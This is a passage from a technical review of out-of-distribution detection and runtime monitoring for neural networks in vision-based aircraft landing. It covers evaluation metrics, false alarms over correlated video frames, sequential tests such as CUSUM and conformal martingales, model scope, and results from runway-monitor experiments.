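AUROC covers all false-alarm rates, most of which are too high for use on an aircraft. FPR95 is measured at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images, which is also too high because it would mean an average of 18 false alarms a minute at six images a second. Two invented scores show how misleading these measures can be. Score A gives 60% of unfamiliar images a value beyond that of any familiar image but cannot tell the other 40% from familiar ones. Score B follows a bell curve for familiar images and the same curve, shifted by two standard deviations, for all unfamiliar images.

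| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 80% | 92% |
| FPR95 (miss rate at 5% false alarms) | 38% | 36% |
| Power at 1% false alarms | 60% | 37% |
| Power at 0.01% false alarms | 60% | 4% |

Score B wins on both standard measures and is nearly useless at the false alarm rate that an aircraft might need.

Both measures are also unaffected by how common unfamiliar inputs are. Fang and colleagues consider this convenient for theory, because the AUROC doesn't change with the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. For the same reason, a pilot can't use it to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct. Neither measure specifies a threshold, so a good value doesn't show whether anyone can set one that still works on a new runway.

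The choice of unfamiliar images affects the results at least as much as the choice of score. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several scores for a generative model trained on small pictures of clothing. The AUROC values for three of them, the plain likelihood, the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, and the correction for compressibility of Serrà and colleagues, are as follows:

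| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Compression correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.8% | 54.6% | 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 16.5% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Photographs of scenes | 100.0% | 99.1% | 50.8% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% |

Each of the three does worst on at least one set. Averaged over all four sets, the likelihood ratio scores 85% and the likelihood 79%. Without the handwritten digits, the likelihood leads with almost 100% to 85%. Whoever assembles a benchmark can therefore change which one ranks first by leaving out a single set.

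Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. DINOv2 ranked first in the 2025 comparison of six pretrained models, but not on fog in the driving benchmark of the same year. The 2026 runway experiments by Dario and colleagues tested only one monitor, so they can't show a change in ranking, but that monitor's power depended just as strongly on the kind of blur.

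## Testing a whole approach

The error rates so far are rates per image, but a pilot flies approaches, and each approach contains hundreds of images. Suppose an approach lasts 100 seconds, the camera takes six images a second, and the monitor flags 1% of familiar images. An approach then contains six false alarms on average among its 600 images. If the images were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

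$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%,$$

so the alarm would sound on nearly every landing. At the other extreme, suppose all the images in an approach have the same score. Then 1% of approaches have 600 false alarms each, and the other 99% have none. The average is still six per approach, so the rate per image does not determine how many approaches have a false alarm.

### How long successive images stay correlated

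The answer depends on how quickly the score changes from frame to frame. The three seconds or so that Balduzzi and colleagues found for their network's errors is an integrated autocorrelation time,

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ is the correlation between errors $t$ frames apart. If frames are independent, $\tau$ is 1. In general, $N$ frames determine an average about as precisely as $N/\tau$ independent ones. Over the real approaches in the training data, $\tau$ came to between 2.72 and 3.52 seconds for the different error components.

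With one effectively independent sample every three seconds (18 frames), a 100-second approach gives about 33 samples. The chance of at least one false alarm is then $1 - 0.99^{33}$, or roughly 28%. This is only an illustration, because the team measured the correlation of the network's errors, not of its out-of-distribution scores. The correlation time also varies between approaches, and ranged from 0.56 to 6.00 seconds on two that the team plotted.

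The 28% figure also relies on the score staying constant for three seconds and then jumping to a new value. A score that keeps changing can have the same correlation time, for instance if each value is 0.89 times the previous one plus random noise. Such a score can cross the threshold at many points within three seconds, so the chance of a false alarm during the approach is more than 80%. The correlation time describes how precise an average is, but it doesn't determine the chance of a false alarm, which depends on the highest score.

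The calculation of $\tau$ first subtracts each approach's mean, so $\tau$ does not reflect similarity across a whole approach. If an unusual runway raises the score by the same amount in every frame, $\tau$ does not change.

### Requiring several flagged images

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for $k$ flagged images among the last $n$. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the monitor flags image $t$ and 0 otherwise. The monitor keeps a running count,

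$$c_t = c_{t-1} + a_t - a_{t-n},$$

and raises an alarm when $c_t \ge k$. With independent frames, the binomial distribution gives the false alarm rate. If the monitor flags 1% of familiar images, the chance of three or more flags among six is about 0.002%, and the chance that this happens anywhere in 600 frames is at most 1.2%. But if scores stay constant for three seconds, one flagged image brings 17 more with it. The rule then raises a false alarm in 28% of approaches, exactly as often as a rule that reacts to a single image.

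The tracking software in the FAA–Daedalean system uses a stricter version, in which all $n$ frames must agree. It starts to track a runway after several consecutive detections and drops it after several consecutive misses. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability that it would lose a runway over five minutes if the network missed the runway in 10% of frames. The probability is 1.6% if five consecutive misses end the track and about one in six million if ten do. They treated frames as independent for simplicity and wrote that a complete assessment would have to include the correlation between frames. If misses came in three-second blocks, five minutes would contain 100 blocks, each with a 10% chance of being a miss, and the tracker would almost certainly lose the runway under either rule.

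Waiting also delays the alarm. If the monitor flags each unfamiliar image independently with probability $q$, the average wait for $k$ flags in a row is

$$\frac{q^{-k} - 1}{1 - q}$$

frames. For $q = 0.95$ and $k = 5$ this is 5.84 frames, or about one second. For $q = 0.5$ it is 62 frames, or more than ten seconds.

### Cumulative sums

Counting flags ignores how far each score lies from the threshold. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the scores themselves. If $z_t$ is the score of image $t$, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, the update is

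$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - \delta),$$

and the alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Subtracting $\delta$ pulls the sum back towards zero while images are familiar. The filter that smooths the aircraft's position could supply a suitable $z_t$, since at every frame it compares the position it predicted with the one the network measured. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest monitoring the statistics of this difference over time.

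Suppose the score follows a bell curve and an unfamiliar source shifts it up by one standard deviation. The best choice is then $\delta = 0.5$, and for independent frames the probability of a false alarm within $N$ frames is at most $N e^{-h}$. With $h = 11$, this is 1% for an approach of 600 frames. After the shift, the sum rises by 0.5 per frame on average and reaches 11 after about 22 frames, or just under four seconds. The three-of-six rule would take roughly half a minute. A monitor that reacts to single images would need such a high threshold to keep false alarms to 1% of approaches that it would take 1,200 frames on average to detect the shift, twice the length of the approach.

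Correlation between frames removes most of this gain. If the score stays constant through each three-second block of 18 frames, a single block with a score of 1.11 adds $18 \times (1.11 - 0.5) \approx 11$ to the sum, which is enough to trigger the alarm. About 13% of blocks score at least that high even when every image is familiar, so about 99% of approaches would have a false alarm.

### Betting against familiar images

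The bound $N e^{-h}$ gets weaker as the flight gets longer. Conformal martingales have a false alarm bound that holds however long the monitor runs. They work on the conformal p-values of successive images, and *WATCH* and similar work describe them as a series of bets, so *WATCH* (2025) calls the running total "wealth". The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at each frame that the p-value will be small. One common bet gives

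$$M_t = M_{t-1}\cdot \varepsilon\, p_t^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 1% multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 25% leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 100% halves it. If the p-value is uniformly distributed, as it should be for familiar images, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. Each factor is therefore an *e-value*, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and the wealth is the product of these e-values.

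A gambler who only makes fair bets is unlikely ever to become rich. Ville's inequality, which *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) takes as its starting point, makes this precise:

$$\Pr\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, whether the approach takes one minute or ten. For the shift of one standard deviation, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the wealth typically grows by about half per frame, so it passes 100 after about 11 frames if the images are unfamiliar from the start.

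If the change comes later, the delay is much longer, because the gambler keeps losing money on familiar images. After 30 seconds the wealth has typically fallen below $10^{-15}$, and winning it back takes more than 15 seconds. One remedy is to divide the initial wealth into 600 equal parts and start betting with one part at each frame. The bound still holds, and the alarm comes about four seconds after the change.

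The bound needs p-values that are independent and uniform. A fixed calibration set does not quite achieve this even when the images are exchangeable, because an unlucky draw biases every p-value in the same direction. The exact version avoids this by adding each new score to the calibration scores after testing it. Video frames are a bigger problem. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) warn in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that the wealth keeps growing on a sequence of camera images even when every image is in-distribution.

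In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect with simulated forecasts instead of images. Each score summarised the error of a 96-step forecast, and consecutive forecasts overlapped in 95 steps. They set the alarm for a 5% false alarm rate, which allows about 3 false alarms in 60 runs. With fresh noise in every forecast, 2 or 3 runs had a false alarm. With overlapping forecasts, 58 or 59 did, although the process that generated the data had not changed. Testing only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee.

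The equivalent for a landing system would be to test one image every three seconds, so the 11 frames needed for an alarm would take 33 seconds, a third of the approach. Even widely spaced images show the same runway, so an unusual runway can produce low p-values throughout the approach. The wealth then grows even though the runway belongs to the development distribution.

Bets can also use a model of how the score normally changes from one frame to the next. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors of this kind, which test a model's predictions for each step and do not assume exchangeability. If the model predicts that a high score will tend to stay high, the monitor does not count that persistence as evidence against the model. But the monitor tests the model, so it may raise an alarm on a familiar approach if the model of familiar approaches is wrong.

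The table compares the rules on a familiar approach of 600 frames. The last column assumes that scores stay constant for three seconds at a time.

| Rule | False alarm per approach, independent frames | False alarm per approach, three-second blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One image flagged at 1% | 99.8% | 28% |
| Three of six images flagged at 1% | at most 1.2% | 28% |
| Cumulative sum, $\delta = 0.5$, $h = 11$ | at most 1% | 99% |
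| Martingale, $\varepsilon = 0.5$, alarm at 100 | at most 1% | nearly 40% |

### Setting the threshold on whole approaches

Engineers can avoid modelling the correlation by treating each approach as a single example. They choose a statistic, which can be the raw score, the count, the cumulative sum or the wealth, and record its highest value in each of $K$ familiar approaches not used in development. In flight, the alarm sounds as soon as the statistic is high enough to place the current approach among the top $\lfloor \alpha(K+1) \rfloor$ of the $K+1$ approaches. By the ranking argument for single images, at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar approaches has a false alarm, however the frames within an approach are correlated.

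Testing a whole approach requires more data. A false alarm rate of 1% needs at least 99 calibration approaches, or 99 runways if approaches to the same runway are alike. The FAA–Daedalean flight tests comprised 18 approaches, which could support a rate no lower than 1 in 19, or 5.3%. The calibration approaches also have to be exchangeable with those in service. For example, if longer approaches are more common in service than in calibration, false alarms become more frequent because the statistic has more time to reach a high value.

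### Delays and false alarms in robot experiments

Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitor on single images, and Valentin and colleagues did the same with the consistency check of their 2025 landing system, so neither experiment gives a false alarm rate per approach. The closest recent experiments on sequences come from robotics, where researchers usually count false alarms per episode (one complete attempt at a task). Most of their monitors are designed to detect signs that the robot is failing rather than unfamiliar images, but the timing problem is the same.

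*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) defines the detection time as the moment the score first reaches the threshold, and notes that researchers often calibrate this threshold on complete episodes. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) compares monitors for robots that act on camera images and instructions. It counts a successful episode as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any point. Across 112 combinations of detectors and test conditions, the median false-alarm rate was 9.7%, close to the intended level.

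The false alarm rate matches the intended rate less closely when the surroundings are new. *MOON* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow written directions through buildings. The researchers calibrated it on new paths through the buildings used for training, then tested it in other buildings. On one collection of routes, false alarms occurred in 152 of 1,173 successful episodes, or 13.0% against an intended 10%, an excess too large to attribute to chance. On another, the rate was 8.0% against 7.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The equivalent mistake in aviation would be to calibrate a monitor on new approaches to the training runways, then use it at other runways. The median alarm came 13 steps after the robot left its route on the first collection and 21 steps after on the second, partly because the monitor averaged its score over recent steps. On the first collection,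 43.7% of the failures triggered no alarm.

A detector can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well and still raise the alarm very late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares out-of-distribution detectors for agents trained by trial and error, in episodes of 334 steps. The detector with the highest AUROC took an average of 271.9 steps to raise an alarm after the disturbance began. Its threshold was the highest score on any held-out familiar data. Most unfamiliar scores stayed below that threshold until late in the episode, even when they were higher than normal for that moment. A threshold that varied with time, like the distance bands for runway images, might have allowed earlier alarms.

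When the disturbance was a delay in the agent's observations, the same detector took 322.8 steps to detect it. Another took 72.6, although its AUROC of 53% was barely better than guessing. Such a detector may raise alarms so often that some happen to fall after the change. *ReAP* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a robot arm. With one of the two control systems it tested, the monitors that warned earlier than the paper's own also raised substantially more false alarms. Its average lead time includes only the failures that a monitor detected. A monitor that catches only the most obvious failures could therefore look fast, so the detection delay is hard to interpret without the share of episodes missed.

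The clearest example with camera images and a known change is an older study by Cai and Koutsoukos, who tested their detectors on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle, with a camera running at 20 frames a second. Rain gradually increased, and in 92 of 200 episodes it exceeded the heaviest rain in the training data. One detector combined the p-values of the latest frames in a sliding window. With a 20-frame window and the higher of two thresholds, it detected all 92 changes, after an average of 13.3 frames (0.7 seconds), and raised no false alarms in the other 108 episodes. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per episode, at 95% confidence. Even this limit is probably optimistic, because the researchers searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames and do not describe a separate set of episodes for the final test.

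### Comparing batches of flights

Some changes are too small to detect within one approach but become clear over many. Suppose a camera's images slowly darken as it ages, until their average brightness has fallen by a tenth of a standard deviation. A test that flags the darkest 1% of familiar images now flags 1.3%, which nobody would notice in a single flight. But the average brightness of 2,500 independent images has a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift, so a batch test at the 1% level would detect the shift more than 99% of the time.

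If each approach provides as much information as 33 independent images, it takes about 75 approaches to match the precision of 2,500 independent images. But if a quarter of the variation in brightness is between approaches, because of differences in weather or runway, the same precision takes about 680 approaches. Taking more images per approach would hardly reduce this number.

A batch test can also detect a change in which no single image is unusual. Suppose 20% of the development approaches were to coastal airports, but 50 of an operator's first 100 approaches are. Every image may look like one in the development data, so a single-image test would miss the change. A batch test can detect it because only about 20 coastal approaches were expected, with a standard deviation of 4. The average error measured on the development data may then no longer apply to this operator's approaches.

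The ranking method works for batches too. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compute one number for each of $K$ familiar batches and compare a new batch's number with those. If the batches are exchangeable, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% when $\alpha$ is 5% and $K$ is 99. They work with tabular data instead of images. Their number measures how easily the model can be retrained to contradict its original answers on the new batch while still answering correctly on familiar examples. They chose this measure because ordinary comparisons of inputs also react to harmless changes and, with a large enough batch, will detect a difference too small to affect a landing.

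An airline would probably want to test continuously as flights come in, and betting is easier to justify here because each flight can count as one observation. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a network to tell which of two episodes is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network has a 50% chance of being right. Each correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 100, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Raising an alarm takes at least 13 episodes, even if every answer is correct. In tests that included a simulated aircraft taxiing by camera, the method detected gradual changes up to eleven times as fast as an earlier martingale method.

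Luo and colleagues write that their method should not be used to trigger a safety response to a sudden event within an episode. A batch alarm means that the flights differ as a group from the development data, though most of the individual images may be ordinary. A batch can also raise no alarm and still contain a dangerous image, because one frame among 10,000 barely changes an average. Operators can use batch tests to decide when to clean a camera, and manufacturers can use them to decide when to collect more data, but the aircraft still needs a test that runs during the approach.

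## An unfamiliar image and a wrong output are different things

Every test described so far checks whether images resemble the development data, but a pilot needs to know whether the guidance is right. Networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar images, but they can also get an unfamiliar image right or a familiar one wrong. A landing system has to deal with three separate questions: whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, whether the image is like the training data, and whether the network's output is right for that image.

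The last question defines the *model scope*, the set of inputs on which a particular network gives an acceptable output. If $f(x)$ is the right answer for image $x$, $\hat f(x)$ the network's answer, $m$ the distance between them and $c$ the largest acceptable error, the model scope is

$$S = \{x : m(\hat f(x), f(x)) \le c\}.$$

Retraining the network or choosing another tolerance $c$ changes the model scope, even if the design domain and the training data stay the same.

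| Within the design domain | Like the training data | Output right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An ordinary approach in clear weather |
| Yes | Yes | No | A clear approach to one of two parallel runways, where the network locates the other one |
| Yes | No | Yes | A runway of unusually pale concrete, which the network locates correctly |
| Yes | No | No | A smear on the lens that makes the network misplace two corners |
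| No | Yes | Yes | An approach slightly steeper than the limits allow, of a kind the training set happens to include |
| No | No | Yes | Fog thin enough for the network to find the runway |
| No | No | No | The last landing in Florida, when the detector found no runway in the dark |

The parallel-runway error is especially dangerous because the aircraft is within its limits and the image looks ordinary. The pale runway has the opposite problem, since an alarm would withhold good guidance. The steep approach is a plausible example, as more than a third of the training images in the first version of LARD lie outside the operating limits that Dario and colleagues set. Sorting images this way requires a published design domain, and Bougacha and colleagues observe that work on vision-based landing rarely describes one in detail.

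### A perfect detector would still miss errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of model scope in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that out-of-distribution detection is only a proxy for catching wrong outputs. Researchers look for unfamiliar inputs because they expect networks to fail on them.

A network makes more errors on unfamiliar images, but it can still classify many of them correctly. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. All the brightened photographs come from a new distribution, yet the network was still right on about four out of five after the first step, so a detector that rejected every photograph at that step would mostly reject correct answers.

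To test the proxy at its best, the team simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. This is easy in an experiment because the researchers know where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and ran two networks on all 27 pairs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the perfect detector typically caught less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or crafted to mislead the network.

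Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, misses the errors a network makes on familiar images. The share of errors it catches therefore depends on how many of the images are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the detector catches 5,000 of 5,050 errors, or 99%. If one in a hundred is unfamiliar, it catches 100 of 199, or about half. Unfamiliar images are presumably rare on an aircraft, so errors on familiar images could easily make up most of the total.

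Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best one for detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best for detecting the network's errors. They therefore recommend judging monitors by how well they detect errors, which can be measured with labelled test images. They suggest fitting a monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong, because otherwise the monitor treats those images as examples of safe inputs. With one simple monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

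### Scores that measure something else

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept unfamiliarity as a target, unlike Guérin and colleagues, but argue that the usual scores don't measure it. A distance score measures how far an image's features are from the training features, and a confidence score measures how unsure the network is about which label to assign. Neither establishes whether the image comes from another distribution.

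In one example, a network was trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart. This task didn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it gave the two similar features. A Mahalanobis distance on those features ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

A better distance measure can help only if the features capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which gave it information that no real monitor has. Even with the largest model they tested, a version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of photographs was more than five percentage points below perfect. They also found that restricting a Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than ten points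 on average. But the features that helped with one unfamiliar set made the score worse on others, so engineers would have to know where the unfamiliar images would come from before choosing the features.

Confidence scores did badly too, missing more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. They also tended to flag familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label fits. The 2021 landing system had a similar problem with distant runways, which were familiar but hard to read.

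Li and colleagues have another objection to scores based on uncertainty about a network's parameters, such as disagreement within an ensemble. More training data reduces this uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, and the score would no longer respond to unfamiliar images, even though such images would still exist.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data may not give the best score. In one example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow the same curve centred on 2. A score based on the familiar density rises with distance from 0 in either direction, and ranks an unfamiliar value above a familiar one about 86% of the time. Scoring higher values as more unusual raises this to 92%, but only because we know which side the unfamiliar values lie on.

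These experiments mostly used classifiers of everyday photographs, so the percentages don't transfer to a network that locates runway corners, but the argument about features does. Engineers want a runway network to find the same corners with or without haze, but if haze doesn't change the network's features, it doesn't change a distance score computed from them either. Li and colleagues see a conflict between coping with a change and detecting it, and advise engineers to decide which a network should do. Guérin and colleagues would not want an alarm anyway if the corners are still right.

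### No right answer to compare with in flight

Model scope is a good standard for evaluating a monitor, but a monitor can't check it directly, because that would require the right answer for each image. If the aircraft had that answer, it would not need the network. Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical" for this reason. In flight, every monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

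Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign for two reasons. First, a score computed from the image alone doesn't depend on the network's estimate of its own accuracy. Valentin and colleagues warned in 2025 that this estimate may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. Second, the error rate measured on test images doesn't apply to an unfamiliar image, so although the output may still be right, engineers lack their main evidence for trusting it.

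We can use labelled images to measure how well a monitor's alarms predict a network's errors. If the network is wrong on 40% of the images the monitor flags and 2% of those it accepts, an alarm is a valuable warning. If the network is wrong on 20% of both, an alarm is no evidence of an error, however well the monitor recognises unfamiliar images.

### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues, from the electronics company Thales and the French research organisations LAAS-CNRS and ONERA, collected the data for such a comparison in an experiment published in April 2026. They took a pretrained version of YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, and trained it for 20 more passes through 6,410 LARD images of 22 runways. The ordinary test set has 2,212 rendered images of 79 other runways, with one labelled runway per image.

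Whether a detection is right depends on how well the detector's box matches the labelled one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one box}}.$$

The name stands for "intersection over union". Dario and colleagues require a value of at least 0.7, and they count an image as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (They also report that it found 78.1% of the runways. This would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong, so the two figures don't quite agree.)

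This tolerance is strict for distant runways and generous for near ones. A box 10 pixels wide counts as wrong if it is shifted 2 pixels to one side, since the value is then $8/12 = 0.67$. A box 100 pixels wide can be shifted 17 pixels and still count as right. The error rate of 20.2% therefore doesn't measure how often the aircraft's computed position would be unacceptable.

The three monitors check different things:

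- The design-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside a landing cone, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It also limits roll, pitch and yaw. The written domain requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway as well, but this monitor doesn't check those conditions.
- The OOD monitor uses the four image properties of the DLR design.
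- The model-scope monitor uses the network's values just before its final output. The team collected these values for correct detections in the training images, following the advice of Guérin and colleagues, grouped them, and enclosed each group in a box. The monitor flags values that fall outside every box.

Dario and colleagues report three metrics, all as shares of the $n$ test images:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong, rejected}\}}{n}, \quad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong, accepted}\}}{n}, \quad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\#\{\text{right, rejected}\}}{n}.$$

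The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. The second and last columns of this table follow from the published metrics:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 20.5% | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
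| Model scope | 10.6% | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model scope | 27.7% | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together reduce the accepted errors from 20.2% of all images to 10.5%, but most of this reduction comes from using the network less often. The monitors reject 40.8% of all images, including many for which the output was right (31.1% of all images). Rejecting the same number at random would have left 12.0% as accepted errors. Among the images that the monitors accept, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

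The OOD monitor does almost nothing to identify the network's errors on these images. The network was wrong on 21.5% of the images the monitor flagged and 19.9% of those it accepted, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two monitors raises the share of images rejected from 27.7% to 40.8% without lowering the error rate among accepted images.

It is also unclear why this monitor flagged 19.1% of ordinary images. The team mentions, as an example, setting its limits to cut 1% off each end of the four properties. If it used those limits, it should flag at most 8% of images like the training images. Removing the test images that show the runway from outside the landing cone, which might look unusual, would hardly change the alarm rate. The OOD monitor flagged 23% of those images and 18% of the images from inside the cone, and only 4.7% of all images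 triggered both it and the design-domain monitor.

The new runways are a more likely cause, since the monitor's limits reflect only the ground, asphalt and light around the training runways. If so, most of the alarms should come from a minority of runways, and counting alarms by runway would test this. The monitor might then be correctly detecting unfamiliar places. But the network is meant to work at new runways, and the alarms barely distinguish the images it gets wrong from those it gets right.

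Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, since their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. They also conclude that the remaining availability is too low for a safety-critical system.

### The same monitors in fog and blur

The corrupted images are a fairer test of the OOD monitor, whose purpose is to detect such changes. The aircraft's recorded position stays the same in these images, so the design-domain monitor can't react to the corruption. Two of the 15 corrupted sets show opposite failures of the OOD monitor:

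| | Severe fog | Medium frosted blur |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| Wrong and accepted | 1.2% | 32.7% |
| Right and rejected | 66.6% | 13.4% |
| Share of wrong outputs flagged | 96% | 16% |
| Share of right outputs flagged | 94% | 22% |

In severe fog, the monitor stops nearly all the errors because it rejects nearly everything. It detects the fog well but can't pick out the images in which the fog causes an error. In medium frosted blur, which hardly changes the four properties, it misses most of the errors and flags correct outputs slightly more often than wrong ones.

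Whether the rejections in fog are needless depends on which of the three questions we ask. The network's output was right on those images, but the written design domain excludes fog, so the system should not have been in use. The OOD monitor enforced a limit that the design-domain monitor lacked the data to check. Dario and colleagues add that such conditions are rare, which makes a high rejection rate easier to accept. This is a reasonable defence of the alarms in fog, but it doesn't address the blurred images that the monitor accepts even though the network's output is wrong.

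The model-scope monitor was less useful on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. In severe noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. It also rejected almost half of the few correct outputs. A likely reason for the missed errors is that the detector draws no box in heavy noise, which leaves this monitor with no values to check. A monitor designed to recognise errors can therefore be worse at it than one that checks only the image. Dario and colleagues suggest filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

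### Do the runway corners fit together?

A monitor can also compare the network's output with something the engineers know independently. For example, the geometric check in the 2025 landing system tests whether the four corners fit a runway of known dimensions. Valentin and colleagues adapted it from Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to look for faulty signals. A receiver with more signals than it needs can test whether they agree on one position, and the corners likewise supply two more coordinates than the calculation needs.

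The team tried the check on a network trained with LARD images. On the 1,261 validation images, the misfit between the predicted corners and the best-fitting view of the runway closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. They then altered the predictions to put the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place, a mistake they had seen the network make. The altered predictions had clearly larger misfits than the unaltered ones, because no aircraft position could produce such a view.

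This test depends on the network's uncertainties being accurate. The team found them slightly too small and suggested increasing the standard deviations by about 20%. Without this correction, errors 20% larger than predicted would multiply the squared misfit by 1.44, so a threshold meant for 5% false alarms would produce 12.5%, and one meant for 0.1% would produce 0.8%. If the uncertainties are too large instead, the misfit shrinks and the test misses more faults.

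Some faults leave no misfit at all. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, explain why with a linear approximation. Let $v$ be the ordinary noise in the corner coordinates and $e$ the fault, both in units of the predicted uncertainty. Let $H$ describe how the coordinates change when the aircraft moves or turns, and let $H^\dagger$ be the matrix that computes the best-fitting position and orientation from the coordinates. The misfit is then the length of

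$$r = (I - HH^\dagger)(v + e).$$

A fault of the form $e = H\delta$ looks the same as a change $\delta$ in the aircraft's position or orientation. Since $H^\dagger H = I$, the term $(I - HH^\dagger)H\delta$ is zero. The fault moves the computed position by $\delta$ but leaves $r$ unchanged, so no threshold on $r$ can detect it.

Bruvik and colleagues therefore add a *protection level*, a bound on the position error that allows for faults the check has missed. The bound holds with a stated probability, and the system reports that it is unavailable when the bound exceeds the largest tolerable error. The bound is infinite if there is no limit on which faults can occur, so engineers have to list the possible faults, such as one wrong corner, and give each a probability.

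Such a list is easier to justify for satellites, which are separate machines that often fail separately. One network estimates all four corners from one image, so a single cause can displace them all. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated. Measurements from other instruments can strengthen it. If these supply the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain, and the eight corner coordinates give the check five degrees of redundancy instead of two.

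### Margins around the runway box

The corner network can only work if its crop contains the whole runway, and a good detector often cuts off a little of it. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, trained a slightly larger detector from the same YOLOv5 family on LARD images. Its average precision, a standard summary of missed and false detections, was 96.9% when a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, but 0.8% when the box also had to contain the entire runway. The network and images were the same in both cases, so the model scope depends strongly on what counts as an acceptable output.

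Zouzou and colleagues use conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes. For each calibration image, they measure how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box on the left, right, top and bottom. They then rank these distances separately for each side and choose a margin that is exceeded with a probability of at most $\alpha/4$. Since there are four sides, the chance that the runway extends beyond any of them is at most $\alpha$:

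$$\Pr(\text{true box} \subseteq \text{enlarged box}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha$ set to 30%, the target was for the enlarged boxes to contain the runway 70% of the time. In tests of two detectors, each with fixed margins and with margins proportional to the size of the box, the boxes contained it 73.9% to 77.1% of the time. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side and raised the YOLOv5 detector's stricter average precision from 0.8% to about 57%.

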